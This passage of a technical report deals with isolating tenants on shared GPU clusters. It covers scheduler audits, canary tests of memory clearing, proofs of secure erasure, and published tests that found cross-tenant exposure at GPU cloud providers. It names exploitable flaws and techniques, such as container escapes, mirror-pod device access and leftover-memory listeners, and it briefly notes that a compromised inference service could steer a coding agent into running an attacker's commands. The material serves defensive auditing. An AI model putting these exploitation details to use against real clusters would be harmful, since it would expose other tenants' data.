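Telemetry also has gaps. In *Dcgm-exporter in gke doesnot gives pods,namespace,container names in metrics of mig*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the pod and namespace fields were empty for MIG partitions on A100 GPUs in Google's cloud. An auditor could still see that a partition was in use, but not whose job was using it. Telemetry can also miss short jobs that start and end between two measurements. When a whole GPU is passed through to a tenant's virtual machine, the operator has to rely on the hypervisor's records instead of telemetry.

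An audit query can also fail without returning an error. *Whose GPUs are these, anyway?* (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, 2026) describes a shared telemetry system built by engineers at Adobe. Half of the early complaints about missing data came from queries that used a metric name the exporter didn't produce. In an audit, such a query would return nothing, the same result as a correct query on a cluster with no violations. The auditor should first test each query on a period when a known job was using a GPU. The engineers also keep tenants out of the shared store, which is sensible because telemetry reveals when other tenants' jobs run.

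The records need to identify the physical machine. The tool gpuid, listed in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, records the serial numbers of a node's GPUs and chassis. Its developers point out that several short-lived virtual machines may use one physical host over time. If two of them belong to different tenants, an audit by serial number would catch the handover, whereas an audit by node name would treat them as separate nodes and skip the clearing check.

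### Testing that the scheduler rejects forbidden jobs

An audit finds violations only after they happen. Before relying on a reservation, the operator can submit jobs that should fail.

| Test job | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A low-tier pod with a copied toleration and node selector for the reserved pool | Admission control rejects it |
| A low-tier pod that names a reserved node directly | Admission control rejects it |
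| A low-tier Slurm job sent to the reserved partition | Slurm rejects it, or holds it because of the partition's access rule |
| A second tenant's job aimed at a node in use, where both tenants may use the pool | It waits until the first job has ended and clearing has succeeded |
| A permitted job in the reserved pool | It runs on a reserved node |

The last test matters because a broken cluster that rejects everything would pass most of the others. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* pairs tests the same way for confidential computing. A correct job must receive its decryption key and run, but a job must fail if its software image has been altered or its GPU is not in confidential mode.

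A test of a reserved node should check why a pod was kept off it. A pod that stays pending may be waiting only because the reserved nodes are full, and could start as soon as one is free. The test should look for an error message as specific as the one in SUSE's *CNCF AI Conformance*, which covers a different rule. That test submits a training job that lacks a required field, and the expected message names both the missing field and the admission component that rejected the job. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the evidence to keep for each failure, such as the policy version and the reason for the denial.

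The test program should be harmless, and the target node should have no sensitive job on it, in case the node accepts the program. Kubernetes can also run a request through admission control without saving it. This is a quick check after each policy change, but it doesn't test the scheduler or the kubelet.

Operators should rerun the whole set of tests after every upgrade and every change to a policy, partition or node label. They should also test each cluster separately, since jobs shared "exclusive" nodes on only one of Yeager's two nearly identical Slurm clusters. Another useful test is to stop the external policy tool on a test cluster and confirm that Kubernetes then rejects pods.

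### What Kubernetes AI conformance requires

CNCF certifies platforms that run AI jobs on Kubernetes. The programme started in November 2025 with 18 certified platforms and had 31 by March 2026, according to CNCF (2026). A customer might take the certificate as evidence that tenants can't reach each other's GPUs.

*AI Conformant Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters* (Sabbour and Zhang, 2025) describes one requirement that containers access GPUs only through Kubernetes' device management and the container runtime, which must prevent unauthorized access and interference between jobs. "Interference" could be read broadly enough to include side channels, but the tests that vendors have published are much narrower.

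SUSE runs three pods on a cluster with a single GPU. The first requests the GPU and gets it. The second also requests it and waits. The third starts without requesting a GPU and can't find one.

Oracle's *Verifying GPU Accelerator Isolation* describes two tests. In the first, a container without a claim to a GPU tried to run nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status program, and got the error "command not found". The error is consistent with a lack of access, since the container runtime normally supplies nvidia-smi along with the GPU, but it is weak evidence because a tenant could bring another program that accesses the GPU directly. A better test would include such a program in the container. The second test was meant to show that one pod can't use another's GPU. Oracle ran a standard Kubernetes test that checks whether devices go to the right containers, and it passed. Trying to open the other pod's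 GPU and failing would be stronger evidence.

dims (2026), a developer contributing to an NVIDIA project, automated the test of a pod without a claim, so operators can rerun this type of check at little cost.

SUSE's list of requirements, which runs up to Kubernetes 1.37, includes none for clearing GPU memory or reserving nodes. SUSE meets the GPU-sharing requirement by using time-slicing, which doesn't isolate memory between replicas. Version 1.37 adds a requirement for sandboxing, but that doesn't address leftover data or leaks through a shared GPU.

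The certificate is also based largely on what the vendor reports. Kuo (2025), in *Published*, announced that CNCF would at first certify platforms based on a completed questionnaire. Vendors add public evidence for CNCF to review, according to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*. In March 2026, CNCF planned to move to automated tests that year, but Cozystack (2026), which makes a platform for running Kubernetes clusters, still qualified that September with a self-assessment against twelve requirements. The certificate is reasonable evidence that Kubernetes controls who gets a GPU, but an operator still has to test everything else.

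### Flaws that let a node bypass its restrictions

Audits and rejection tests both depend on Kubernetes enforcing its own limits on nodes. In 2025, Kubernetes disclosed a flaw in NodeRestriction, the component that stops a kubelet from changing its node's protected labels. NodeRestriction also checks which GPUs and other devices a node's pods may use under Dynamic Resource Allocation, Kubernetes' newer system for assigning devices. Because of the flaw, it made this check when a node updated a pod's status but not when the node created a pod.

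A compromised node could exploit this flaw, CVE-2025-4563, by creating a mirror pod, which is the API server's record of a pod that the kubelet started by itself. The mirror pod could use devices the node had no permission to assign. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-4563* lists the affected versions as 1.32.0 to 1.32.5 and 1.33.0 to 1.33.1. Clusters were vulnerable only if they used the new device system.

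Kubernetes rated the flaw 2.7 out of 10, mainly because the attacker must already control a node. That seems fair for most clusters. But the flaw shows why an auditor can't rely on the scheduler's decisions alone, since the scheduler doesn't place mirror pods. The auditor should also search the API log for pods that a node's own account created and compare them with the short list of services supposed to start this way.

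### Problems the records can hide

Anyone who can log in to a node directly may be able to run a program there without the scheduler. The operator can detect this from telemetry if the program uses a GPU, but needs the node's own process list if it uses only the CPU. It is better to block direct logins except during recorded maintenance, and to clear the node after that maintenance.

If a user labels a restricted job "internal", both checks can pass while the job shares a node with other internal work. The audit can't detect this because it takes the tier from the label. The operator can tie the tier to the data by letting only restricted jobs open restricted datasets and model weights, and can then check the storage logs for mislabeled jobs, meaning any that opened restricted files under a lower tier.

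Clock errors can make a bad handover look safe. Suppose a node's clock is 40 seconds slow and clearing finishes at 10:55:20. The node records 10:54:40. If the scheduler, whose clock is correct, starts the next job at 10:55:00, the log shows a 20-second gap, but the job actually started 20 seconds before clearing finished. Operators should synchronize all the clocks and monitor their errors. If every clock is within one second of the true time, the gap between two timestamps can be wrong by up to two seconds, so the audit should flag any gap shorter than that. Making the scheduler wait for confirmation from the clearing system is safer still, because the order then doesn't depend on clocks.

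An attacker who controls the cluster's management system may be able to delete the evidence, so the operator should immediately copy each record to a separate system where the cluster's administrators can't change or delete it. Each record can also include a cryptographic hash of the one before it, so that removing or editing a record breaks the chain. Because an attacker with access to the whole log could rebuild the chain, the operator has to regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. The chain protects only records that reached the log, so the operator still has to compare the log with telemetry.

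A clearing event can be logged as successful even though data survived on the GPU or a disk. Comparing timestamps will not reveal this failure, so the operator has to put known data on the node, carry out a handover and search for what is left.

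## Testing clearing with planted data

A clearing conformance test plants canaries, which are random values long enough that they almost never occur by chance. Finding one after the handover shows that clearing failed.

### The test, step by step

1. Generate a new canary and check that it isn't already on the node. Record the GPUs' serial numbers, the driver and firmware versions, and the clearing settings.
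2. Under one tenant's account, fill each kind of memory with canaries. Note how much the program managed to fill.
3. End the job.
4. Perform the handover with the same scripts that production uses.
5. Under another tenant's account, allocate as much memory as possible and search it before writing anything to it.
6. Record how much memory the program searched, which canaries it found and where, and any other data that wasn't zero.

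In step 5, writing to the memory before searching it would overwrite any planted data that remains. The tester also has to avoid allocation functions that zero memory, because the search would then find only zeros. A small allocation isn't enough, since it may land in memory that the driver happened to clear.

Each canary should include its location. In a 32-byte block, for example, 16 random bytes can identify the test run and the other 16 can give the memory type and position. If the only canaries left are in the last few gigabytes, something may have interrupted the wipe.

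| Memory | How to plant canaries | How to search | How to turn clearing off for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip GPU memory | Fill everything the driver will allocate | Allocate everything and read it | Disable the driver's clearing on free |
| Local memory and registers | Run a small program on every multiprocessor | Run a second program that reads without writing | On AMD accelerators, leave the optional clearing mode off |
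| Host memory | Fill free RAM and send prompts containing canaries | Read physical memory from a trusted temporary system | Skip the overwrite at restart |
| Disks | Write files and logs, then delete some of them | Read the whole drive, not just its files | Skip the erase |
| Management controller | Add a harmless test account | List the accounts | Skip the reset |

A program that searches host memory for the canary can find its own copy, which it needs for comparison. To avoid this, the program can store the canary with every bit flipped, then flip the bits of each value it reads before comparing the two.

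### The positive control

If the search finds no canaries, either clearing worked or the search failed to detect them. To distinguish these cases, the operator runs a positive control by turning clearing off on a test machine that holds no tenant's data, repeating the whole procedure and confirming that the search now finds the canaries. When the operator turns clearing back on and repeats the test on the same machine, the search should find none.

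The control is especially important for on-chip memory, where compilers and programming interfaces can hide a leak. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) presents programs for checking tools that detect GPU memory errors. They include reads of uninitialized off-chip memory, but the developers couldn't establish a reliable correct answer for the same error in local memory. A tester therefore can't assume that such a read returns whatever the last program left there.

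The control also measures how much of the planted data the test can recover. Suppose the operator plants 280 GB of canaries and recovers 270 GB with clearing off. Either something overwrote the other 10 GB or the search couldn't reach it, so a later clean result isn't evidence that clearing worked on that 10 GB.

Some GPUs have no setting that turns off the clearing of on-chip memory, so the operator can't run a control on them. Running the search program on a different GPU that is known to leak at least shows that the program works. But the operator should still record the result on the GPU without a control as "not observed" rather than "passed".

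### The LeftoverLocals programs as a test for on-chip memory

The two programs that Sorensen and Khlaaf used to demonstrate LeftoverLocals already form a canary test. The writer repeatedly fills all of the GPU's local memory with a known value. The listener repeatedly reads local memory without initializing it and copies what it finds into off-chip memory, where the CPU can search for the value. On a server, the two programs can run as different users or in different containers.

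Sorensen and Khlaaf needed some trial and error to get the programs to do this, because a compiler may remove a write whose result is never used, or a read of memory that the program never filled. They had to mark the memory so that the compiler would keep those operations, and they added code to stop other optimizations.

Their results also show why a tester should look for a canary, not just nonzero data. A test that counted every nonzero value as a failure would have reported a leak on the three Arm devices, where the listener never found the canary.

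The programs use the number 123 as their canary, which can easily turn up in ordinary data, so a long random value is better on a cluster. The operator should also run the listener both while the writer is still active, to test switches between tenants, and after the writer has exited, to test a handover. One clean reading isn't enough, because a leak that depends on timing, like the one in the Mesa driver, may appear in only a few attempts.

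For registers, the tester has to edit the compiled program, as Pustelnik and colleagues did.

### How many canaries, samples and handovers are enough

The expected number of false matches is the number of positions searched multiplied by 2^−b, where b is the number of random bits in the canary. Searching 288 GB of GPU memory at every byte offset covers 288 billion positions.

| Random bits in the canary | Expected false matches |
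|---|---|
| 32 | 67 |
| 64 | 0.000000016 |
| 122 | 5 × 10^−26 |

These figures hold whatever the memory contains, because the canary is random. A 32-bit canary is too short. With 122 random bits, as in a standard random identifier (a version 4 UUID), the operator can treat any match as real, provided the canary wasn't in memory before the test.

A GPU can read all of its memory in about a second or less, so there is no reason to search only part of it. Sampling makes more sense for disks. If a fraction f of a disk's positions holds leftover data, the chance that n random samples all miss it is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the disk is uncleared, 300 samples all miss it about 5% of the time.

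Small remnants are much harder to find by sampling. The operator needs about 11,500 samples for a 95% chance of finding 1 GB left on a 3.84 TB drive, and 5.8 million for the same chance of finding a 2 MB file. Sampling can catch an erase that never ran, but a tester looking for a few forgotten files should read the whole drive.

The number of handovers tested also matters, because clearing may fail only occasionally. If each handover independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n handovers is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so if no failures are seen, 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

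| Clean handovers in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A failure rate at the 1% limit would still mean four failed handovers a day in a pool of 20 nodes that each change tenant 20 times a day. At 45 minutes each, 300 full handovers would take more than nine days on one node, or about 11 hours if spread across 20 nodes.

Spreading the tests across nodes also helps because the 3/n rule assumes that handovers are independent, and 300 repeats on one node aren't. If somebody has turned off clearing on another node, no number of tests on the first will reveal it. The operator should include every GPU model, driver version and configuration in the sample, and restart the count after any upgrade or repair.

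### Prompts that remained in host memory

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* used canaries to test software that runs language models on personal computers. The researchers built a test framework called LLAnalyzer, put a fresh 122-bit identifier in each prompt, and later searched for exact copies. They tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, mostly in llama.cpp, on a workstation with 16 GB of RAM and an 8 GB GPU.

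When the model ran on the CPU, 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt remained in the server program's memory after the answer was complete. The researchers then had twelve tenants use the same running server in turn. They recovered prompts from 11 of the 12, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB.

The server makes these copies during routine work, when it parses a request, fits the text into the model's chat format and enlarges a text buffer. When it frees those buffers, the system's memory library keeps them for reuse without erasing them. A patch that cleared some of these places reduced the total to 78 copies and about 3.4 MB, but prompts from the same number of tenants were still readable. The difficulty was finding every copy rather than keeping the server fast, since clearing the key-value cache changed response times by less than 0.6%.

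The researchers repeated the test with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this time with part of the computation on the GPU:

| When they searched host memory | Canaries found |
|---|---|
| After one request | 9 |
| After 10 seconds without further requests | 9 |
| After two more requests | 16 of 16 |
| After the server program ended | 0 |

Moving computation to the GPU therefore didn't remove prompts from host memory, since the CPU still handled the text before and after. The researchers acknowledge that the final result of zero doesn't prove that anything overwrote the physical RAM. The search examined the server program's memory, which stopped belonging to the program when it ended.

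LLAnalyzer also tested other ways for prompts to escape:

- The desktop program LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default, and the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off one setting stopped this. They found no such copies from Ollama, a similar program.
- With llama.cpp's option for saving conversations turned on, one tenant could load another's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. The model then repeated the secret in 126 of them.
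- When several clients shared a cache of prompt beginnings, response times revealed whether someone had already sent a given beginning. The two cases were completely distinguishable for all four models, even over the internet.
- More than 12 million attempts to load malformed model files produced no crash.

A collaborator reran the framework on a separate research server and reported matching results.

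The study provides limited evidence about clusters. Its attacker ran under the same user account as the model server, while another tenant's job would normally run under a different one. The GPU test covered one model with only part of its computation on the GPU, whereas a cluster would usually run different serving software with the whole model in GPU memory. The counts cover only host memory, so they don't show whether GPU memory was clear.

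The study is more relevant to what happens inside a single job. Any model server has to parse requests and prepare text on the CPU, so extra copies of that text are likely in cluster software too. An operator whose tenants share a server process should plant canaries in one tenant's prompts and look for them in the process's memory, its logs and the other tenants' answers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* also sets a useful standard for reporting that nothing leaked. The researchers ran a positive control and checked that their instruments worked, that the server was still running after the trial and that the result was repeatable.

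### What a clean result leaves open

If the next tenant's program reads only zeros, the driver may have cleared the memory when the first job freed it or only when the next job allocated it. To find out which, the operator has to read the freed memory with administrator tools on a test machine, after the first job ends and before anything else allocates it.

An ordinary program can't reach all of a GPU's memory, because of fragmentation and the region the driver reserves. If the search covers 280 GB of a 288 GB GPU, the report should state that the test left about 3% of the memory unexamined. An administrator's tool may reach more.

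Crashes need separate trials because a driver crash can destroy the list of pending erasures. The operator should at least test a killed job, a driver crash, a sudden restart of the whole node and an interruption during the wipe. With the chunk-by-chunk erasure that Gu and colleagues described, a crash partway through could leave some chunks intact. Varying the moment of the crash makes the test more likely to catch this.

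The 3/n rule applies separately to each way a job can end. If 300 normal exits and ten driver crashes all test clean, the upper limit on the rate of failed clearing is 1% for normal exits but about 26% for driver crashes (the 3/n shortcut gives 30%, and is less accurate for so few trials).

### Proofs of secure erasure

A canary test relies on the node's own software. Modified firmware could return zeros to the search program while keeping the old data elsewhere. An operator checking for ordinary faults can reasonably accept that risk. A customer or inspector who doesn't trust the operator may want a proof of secure erasure, in which a device shows that it has filled its memory with data supplied by someone else, leaving no room for older data.

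*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for small devices such as wireless sensors. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the device enough random data to fill its writable memory. The device stores the data and sends it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it correctly has no space left for old data or malicious code.

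Instead of sending all the data back, the device can return a short checksum that depends on a secret key. The verifier uses the last part of the random data as the key, so the device can't calculate the checksum as the data arrives and discard the data, as it could with an ordinary hash. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, receiving the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

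The verifier can save more time by checking only randomly chosen blocks. In Perito and Tsudik's example, a device with 5,120 blocks cheats on 1% of them, and the verifier checks 512. They give the chance of catching it as 99.94%, but this appears to be a slip, since their formula gives about 99.4%.

The proof has gaps even on a small device. The random data can't fill all of the memory, because the program that answers the verifier needs some of it to run and overwriting certain addresses would disrupt the hardware. The method also assumes that the device gets no outside help. If the device can send the random data to another computer, that computer can answer the verifier while the old data stays on the device.

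A GPU server already contains a helper in its host memory, which may total 2 TB, compared with 288 GB on one GPU. A dishonest system could put the verifier's data in host memory and keep the old tenant's data on the GPU. It could also move the old data to host memory and fill the GPU with the verifier's data.

Time limits on replies help against data stored in the wrong place. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced the single answer with many quick rounds. In each round, the verifier asks for one random block and allows only a short time for the reply. A helper that is too far away can't reply in time, so the device doesn't have to be completely isolated. The researchers proved their protocols secure against such a helper.

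Two of their three protocols also avoid sending enough data to fill the whole memory. The verifier sends a short random value, and the device uses it to calculate a long series of values that depend on one another. If the device throws some away, recalculating them takes longer than the time limit. Such a proof aims only to show that the device has filled its memory. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish it from a data-erasure tool, which tries to make old data unrecoverable even by advanced forensic methods.

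In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey tried this approach on AI servers with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. At first, filling 130 GiB required more than 2,000 times as many intermediate values as the memory could hold, which would have taken about 61 hours on the CPU. Dividing the memory into smaller chunks cut the computation sharply. The estimated time for one compute tray of a GB200 system is 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them.

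The time limit in these experiments was one millisecond. A cheating server's CPU could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but would need at least 65,536 to replace a missing value, so the limit prevents recalculation. It probably doesn't prevent the server from fetching the value from another part of the same machine, or even from a neighbouring server, since data-centre switches add only microseconds. samdorey therefore requires the server to fill all its memory and disks at the same time, and warns that data could also move between servers.

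Even then, drivers and the operating system occupy memory that the test can't fill. The goal is to keep this below 1 GiB, which is a tiny share of the machine's memory but can hold more than 100 million words of text. The method is therefore better at ruling out a hidden copy of a large model than at proving that no prompt survived.

### Timed challenges to GPU memory

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) measured how well timing can reveal where a GPU keeps its data. They wanted to detect undeclared use of a GPU when neither the GPU nor its host can be trusted.

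The researchers placed a 60 GB block of random data in an H100's memory. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, a challenger sent fresh random numbers, and the GPU had to combine them with the block in a hash calculation. The calculation reads the block in an order that is hard to predict, so the GPU needs fast access to all of it. Across 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in host memory. They also saw a delay when a 72-billion-parameter model took up so much GPU memory that part of the block moved to the host.

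For a handover, the challenge would have to cover much more of the memory. On an 80 GB H100, a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB in which old data could remain. Small amounts of old data are also harder to detect. If the delay is proportional to the amount of data moved, shifting 600 MB of the block to host memory would add only about 3.5 milliseconds, which normal variation might hide.

Monfared and colleagues haven't measured how often the test would wrongly flag a cleared GPU or pass one that still holds old data, and they state that it isn't a cryptographic proof. The test also can't detect old data that has been moved from the GPU to host memory, because the GPU would then have room for the whole block and respond at full speed. To rule that out, the verifier has to fill the host memory and disks during the same test.

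## What tests from a customer's account found in commercial GPU clouds

An operator can audit its scheduler and test whether nodes are cleared between jobs, while a customer who rents GPUs has only an account and the provider's assurances. The customer can still use that account to look for signs of other tenants and try known attacks. In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from such tests across much of the industry.

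Testers using ordinary customer accounts ran extensive tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July, and lighter checks on many others. The providers, mostly "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs), had supplied the clusters for SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings. The testers also interviewed providers and their users.

The testers looked only for configuration mistakes and flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. An attacker with an undisclosed flaw could have done more, so the results show the minimum that was possible on these clusters.

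SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and gave them 90 days to fix the problems. Before publishing, it either received written confirmation of each fix or checked the fix itself. When a provider was slow or hostile, it also informed that provider's customers and investors.

### A Kubernetes cluster shared between tenants

The most serious case involved a provider that used the open-source version of vCluster, which gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane. Tenants still shared nodes and parts of the underlying control plane. From their own account, the testers could see other tenants' namespace names, the labels and taints on nodes, and the resources of the physical servers. NVIDIA advises against this arrangement.

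Three other mistakes made this much worse. All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, the network rules didn't block traffic between tenants by default, and anyone on the internet could reach the kubelet on every node. The testers found three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its jobs, and built one of them in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second account for them, and they ran code in it from their first account.

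One of the other tenants sold language-model inference to the public, partly through the marketplace OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues warn that an attacker could have read its users' prompts and changed the answers. A coding agent that runs commands without asking might then have run the attacker's commands on a user's computer. That is plausible, but the attack the researchers describe reached only their own second account.

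The provider also moved machines between tenants without reinstalling them, so it skipped most of what a full handover requires. This could have let one tenant's data leak to the next, but the testers didn't show that it had, and they don't report searching the machines for an earlier tenant's data.

In its reply, vCluster blamed the provider for ignoring vCluster's documentation. It considers shared nodes acceptable inside one company, but tells cloud providers to use its Private Nodes product for customers who need strong isolation. SemiAnalysis, which had contacted vCluster before publishing, agrees that the provider went against the documentation. vCluster helped the provider change its design. The provider fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations, but this took several reminders over a few months.

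vCluster's defence is convincing as far as it goes, since no documentation recommends exposing every kubelet to the internet. But the rating criteria may have contributed to the confusion. In June 2026, vCluster quoted the ClusterMAX requirement as "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only", and advertised that the criteria named its product. A provider using vCluster with shared nodes could have read that as approval. By September, the criterion explicitly called for Private Nodes instead of Shared Nodes.

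vCluster also points out that this was the second such case. CoreWeave, now one of the top-rated providers, once combined vCluster with shared nodes in an older service, and later spent years building a replacement.

### One monitoring key for every tenant

Another provider gave its customers dashboards in Grafana, a program that displays measurements from a cluster. The testers' dashboard showed their own four nodes and, by mistake, a machine belonging to someone else. After they reported this, the provider limited the display to their own nodes, but the key the dashboard used could still read every tenant's data from Prometheus, the database that stored the measurements.

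The key gave access to GPU activity, the names of Slurm projects and Kubernetes pods, disk usage by directory, and the number and response times of inference requests. The tenants included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. SemiAnalysis says the provider fixed the problem within a week.

These measurements include much of what the attacks on shared GPUs were designed to infer, but they don't contain prompts or weights. Anyone with this key could often have read the name of the job, whereas Nazaraliyev and colleagues had to train a classifier on driver delays to guess which program a neighbour was running. Reserving a whole node for each tenant wouldn't have prevented the leak, because it was in a separate system that collected data from all the nodes.

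### InfiniBand keys that exposed other machines

The testers found two clusters with badly configured InfiniBand keys. In the first, the provider had created a separate partition for the tenant but left the default partition active. The testers could list 532 hostnames and other endpoints, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to remove the default partition and change the SA_Key, a network-management key.

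This case appears to come from an earlier round of tests, which SemiAnalysis completed in November 2025. When SemiAnalysis first wrote about the visible endpoints in its previous set of ratings, the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or reword the sentence. The team said that engineers had corrected the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the date of the test.

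On the second cluster, the testers' nodes belonged to both an isolated partition and the default one, which contained every node. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network but couldn't send a test message between their own four. The provider also hadn't set an M_Key. The provider said it had handed over the cluster in a hurry, before finishing its normal preparation.

In both clusters, the testers could see other machines but didn't try to read data from them. The missing M_Key is more worrying than the list of names, because a hostile tenant might have been able to reconfigure the shared network. In separate checks at a few providers, the testers found at least one host with an open connection to its BlueField card's processors, where a tenant could leave software that survives when the server is reinstalled.

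### The container escape a year later

NVIDIA fixed the container escape CVE-2025-23266 in July 2025, but it still worked on several providers' machines in the 2026 tests. It gave the testers root access to the system running the container. On those machines, that system was a virtual machine, so the escape alone did not give them access to the physical server or another tenant.

The result shows that an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the virtual machine. The testers didn't go on to look for one, so we don't know how hard it would have been to find. Nanos and colleagues list escapes from virtual machines among their general results, but give no details of any.

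Researchers at the security company Wiz provide a better comparison of what happens after an escape, because they tried the same flaw on several named services. They used CVE-2024-0132, an earlier flaw in the same NVIDIA toolkit, before providers knew about it. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, report that it affected more than ten cloud providers, and describe three of them:

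| Service | What the researchers could reach after the escape |
|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | No other tenant's data |
| Replicate | A shared queue that carried customers' prompts and the models' answers |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace | Customers' models, source code and passwords |

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) shows that the escape on Paperspace gave the researchers Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes. On Replicate, a password on the compromised node gave access to the central queue. In both cases, access extended beyond the node because it held credentials for a system that served many customers. A tenant with its own node could still have lost data this way. Wiz worked with NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problems.

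### How common the failures are

SemiAnalysis doesn't give the number of providers that failed each test. It describes some failures at "multiple" providers and others at one, and the same provider may appear in more than one case. Code execution across tenants affected at least one of the 25 providers (4%), but the true share could be several times higher.

The sample isn't random either, because it includes only providers that agreed to lend a cluster to a rating firm. That probably excludes some of the worst providers, and those that took part had a reason to prepare their clusters carefully. But the provider that forgot the M_Key blamed its rush to deliver the test cluster, so some of the mistakes may not have reached paying customers.

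Readers can't check most cases independently because SemiAnalysis doesn't name the providers. The shared Kubernetes cluster is the best-supported case because vCluster dealt with the same provider and confirms the main facts, although vCluster sells a product as the remedy. SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests, since it sells research on GPU clouds and the article promoted its forthcoming ratings. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, state that client payments have no connection to the ratings. Exaggerating would also be risky for the firm, because every provider knows what the testers found on its own cluster.

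The full ratings followed on 23 September. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) covers 77 providers, 19 of which received a medal. CoreWeave and Nebius share the top tier, Platinum. Google Cloud and Oracle have Gold, and Azure fell from Gold to Silver. Another 15 providers received a new "Participation Ribbon" for doing only the minimum.

SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* explains that the system rates providers relative to one another. Security is one of ten categories, alongside others such as price and availability, so a provider with fast networking and good support could earn a medal despite a weakness in how it separates tenants. A customer therefore shouldn't treat a medal as a security certificate.

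### What the audit tool checks

SemiAnalysis released part of its testing as a free command-line tool, cmax. The tool's security audit detects whether it is running in a Slurm or Kubernetes cluster, in a virtual machine, in a container or on a bare-metal server. It then compares the installed driver, container software and firmware versions with a list of minimum safe versions that SemiAnalysis updates daily, and links to the relevant security notice for anything older. It can also run a harmless test of whether CVE-2025-23266 can be exploited on the machine, which is stronger evidence than a version number.

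Version checks can still find problems. In SemiAnalysis's example, one provider with a Bronze medal failed all four checks because its CUDA, Docker, runc (a container program) and network card firmware were outdated. Azure passed the same four checks, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in the Slurm and Kubernetes environments that SemiAnalysis tested.

The tool doesn't check for most of the problems the study found, so a clean report doesn't rule them out. The problems with the monitoring key and the InfiniBand partitions were configuration mistakes, which up-to-date software wouldn't have corrected. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that the tool covers only a small part of its security review, and says it relied on interviews to learn how providers manage firmware, storage and installation.

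| Question | What a customer can find out alone | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software up to date? | Versions on the rented machine | Versions of the hypervisor and other hidden software |
| Can other tenants reach it over the network? | Which other machines it can see | Partition and key settings |
| Does it share a physical server? | Very little from inside a virtual machine | Placement records |
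| Did the provider clear the machine before the tenancy? | Whether readable memory or disks hold old data | Clearing records for that machine |
| Will the provider clear it afterwards? | Nothing, unless the customer gets the same machine back | Clearing records or a joint test |

A customer can also ask for evidence from outside testers. The ClusterMAX rating criteria, as listed in vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*, call for penetration tests with a documented scope that includes the InfiniBand network. A test of only the provider's website and login system would have missed every case described here.

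### Leftover data in a customer's hands

None of SemiAnalysis's published tests checked for data left in GPU memory. The study provides evidence about how providers separate tenants, but almost none about whether a GPU is clear when it passes from one tenant to the next.

At the provider with the shared Kubernetes cluster, the testers controlled two accounts on the same hardware, so they were close to being able to check whether nodes are cleared between customers. They could have planted canaries from one account, asked the provider to hand the node over in its usual way, and searched for them from the other. A provider that knows about such a test might clear that node with special care, so ideally the customer would open the second account without telling the provider. Getting the same machine back is then difficult, and Eclypsium managed it at IBM only by renting many servers.

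In September 2026, the security firm Accomplish used this approach on another cloud and found that customers of Cloudflare Containers could read data that other customers' deleted containers had left on disk. Cloudflare (2026) confirmed the flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), the researchers found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts, each on a server that Cloudflare had chosen, and on 20 of 22 physical machines across four continents.

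The service allocated disk space in 64 KB blocks, and Cloudflare had turned off the setting that normally wipes a block before it is reused. If a new container wrote only 4 KB to a block, the other 60 KB could still hold the previous customer's data. The researchers recovered complete databases, browser profiles and credential files. To protect the owners, their scripts reported only counts and file formats, a good practice for anyone testing a live service.

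Cloudflare first turned wiping back on, and the researchers confirmed on 14 September that their method no longer worked. But old data remained in blocks that running containers already held and in stored copies of container images, so Cloudflare also had to retire every running disk and empty those stores, which it finished on 19 September. An operator who discovers that a GPU driver wasn't set to clear memory when it is freed faces a similar problem, because turning that setting on doesn't erase memory that earlier jobs released.

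Cloudflare searched its records and found no sign that anyone else had used the method. It didn't say how far back those records went or when it had turned wiping off, so the length of the exposure is unknown.

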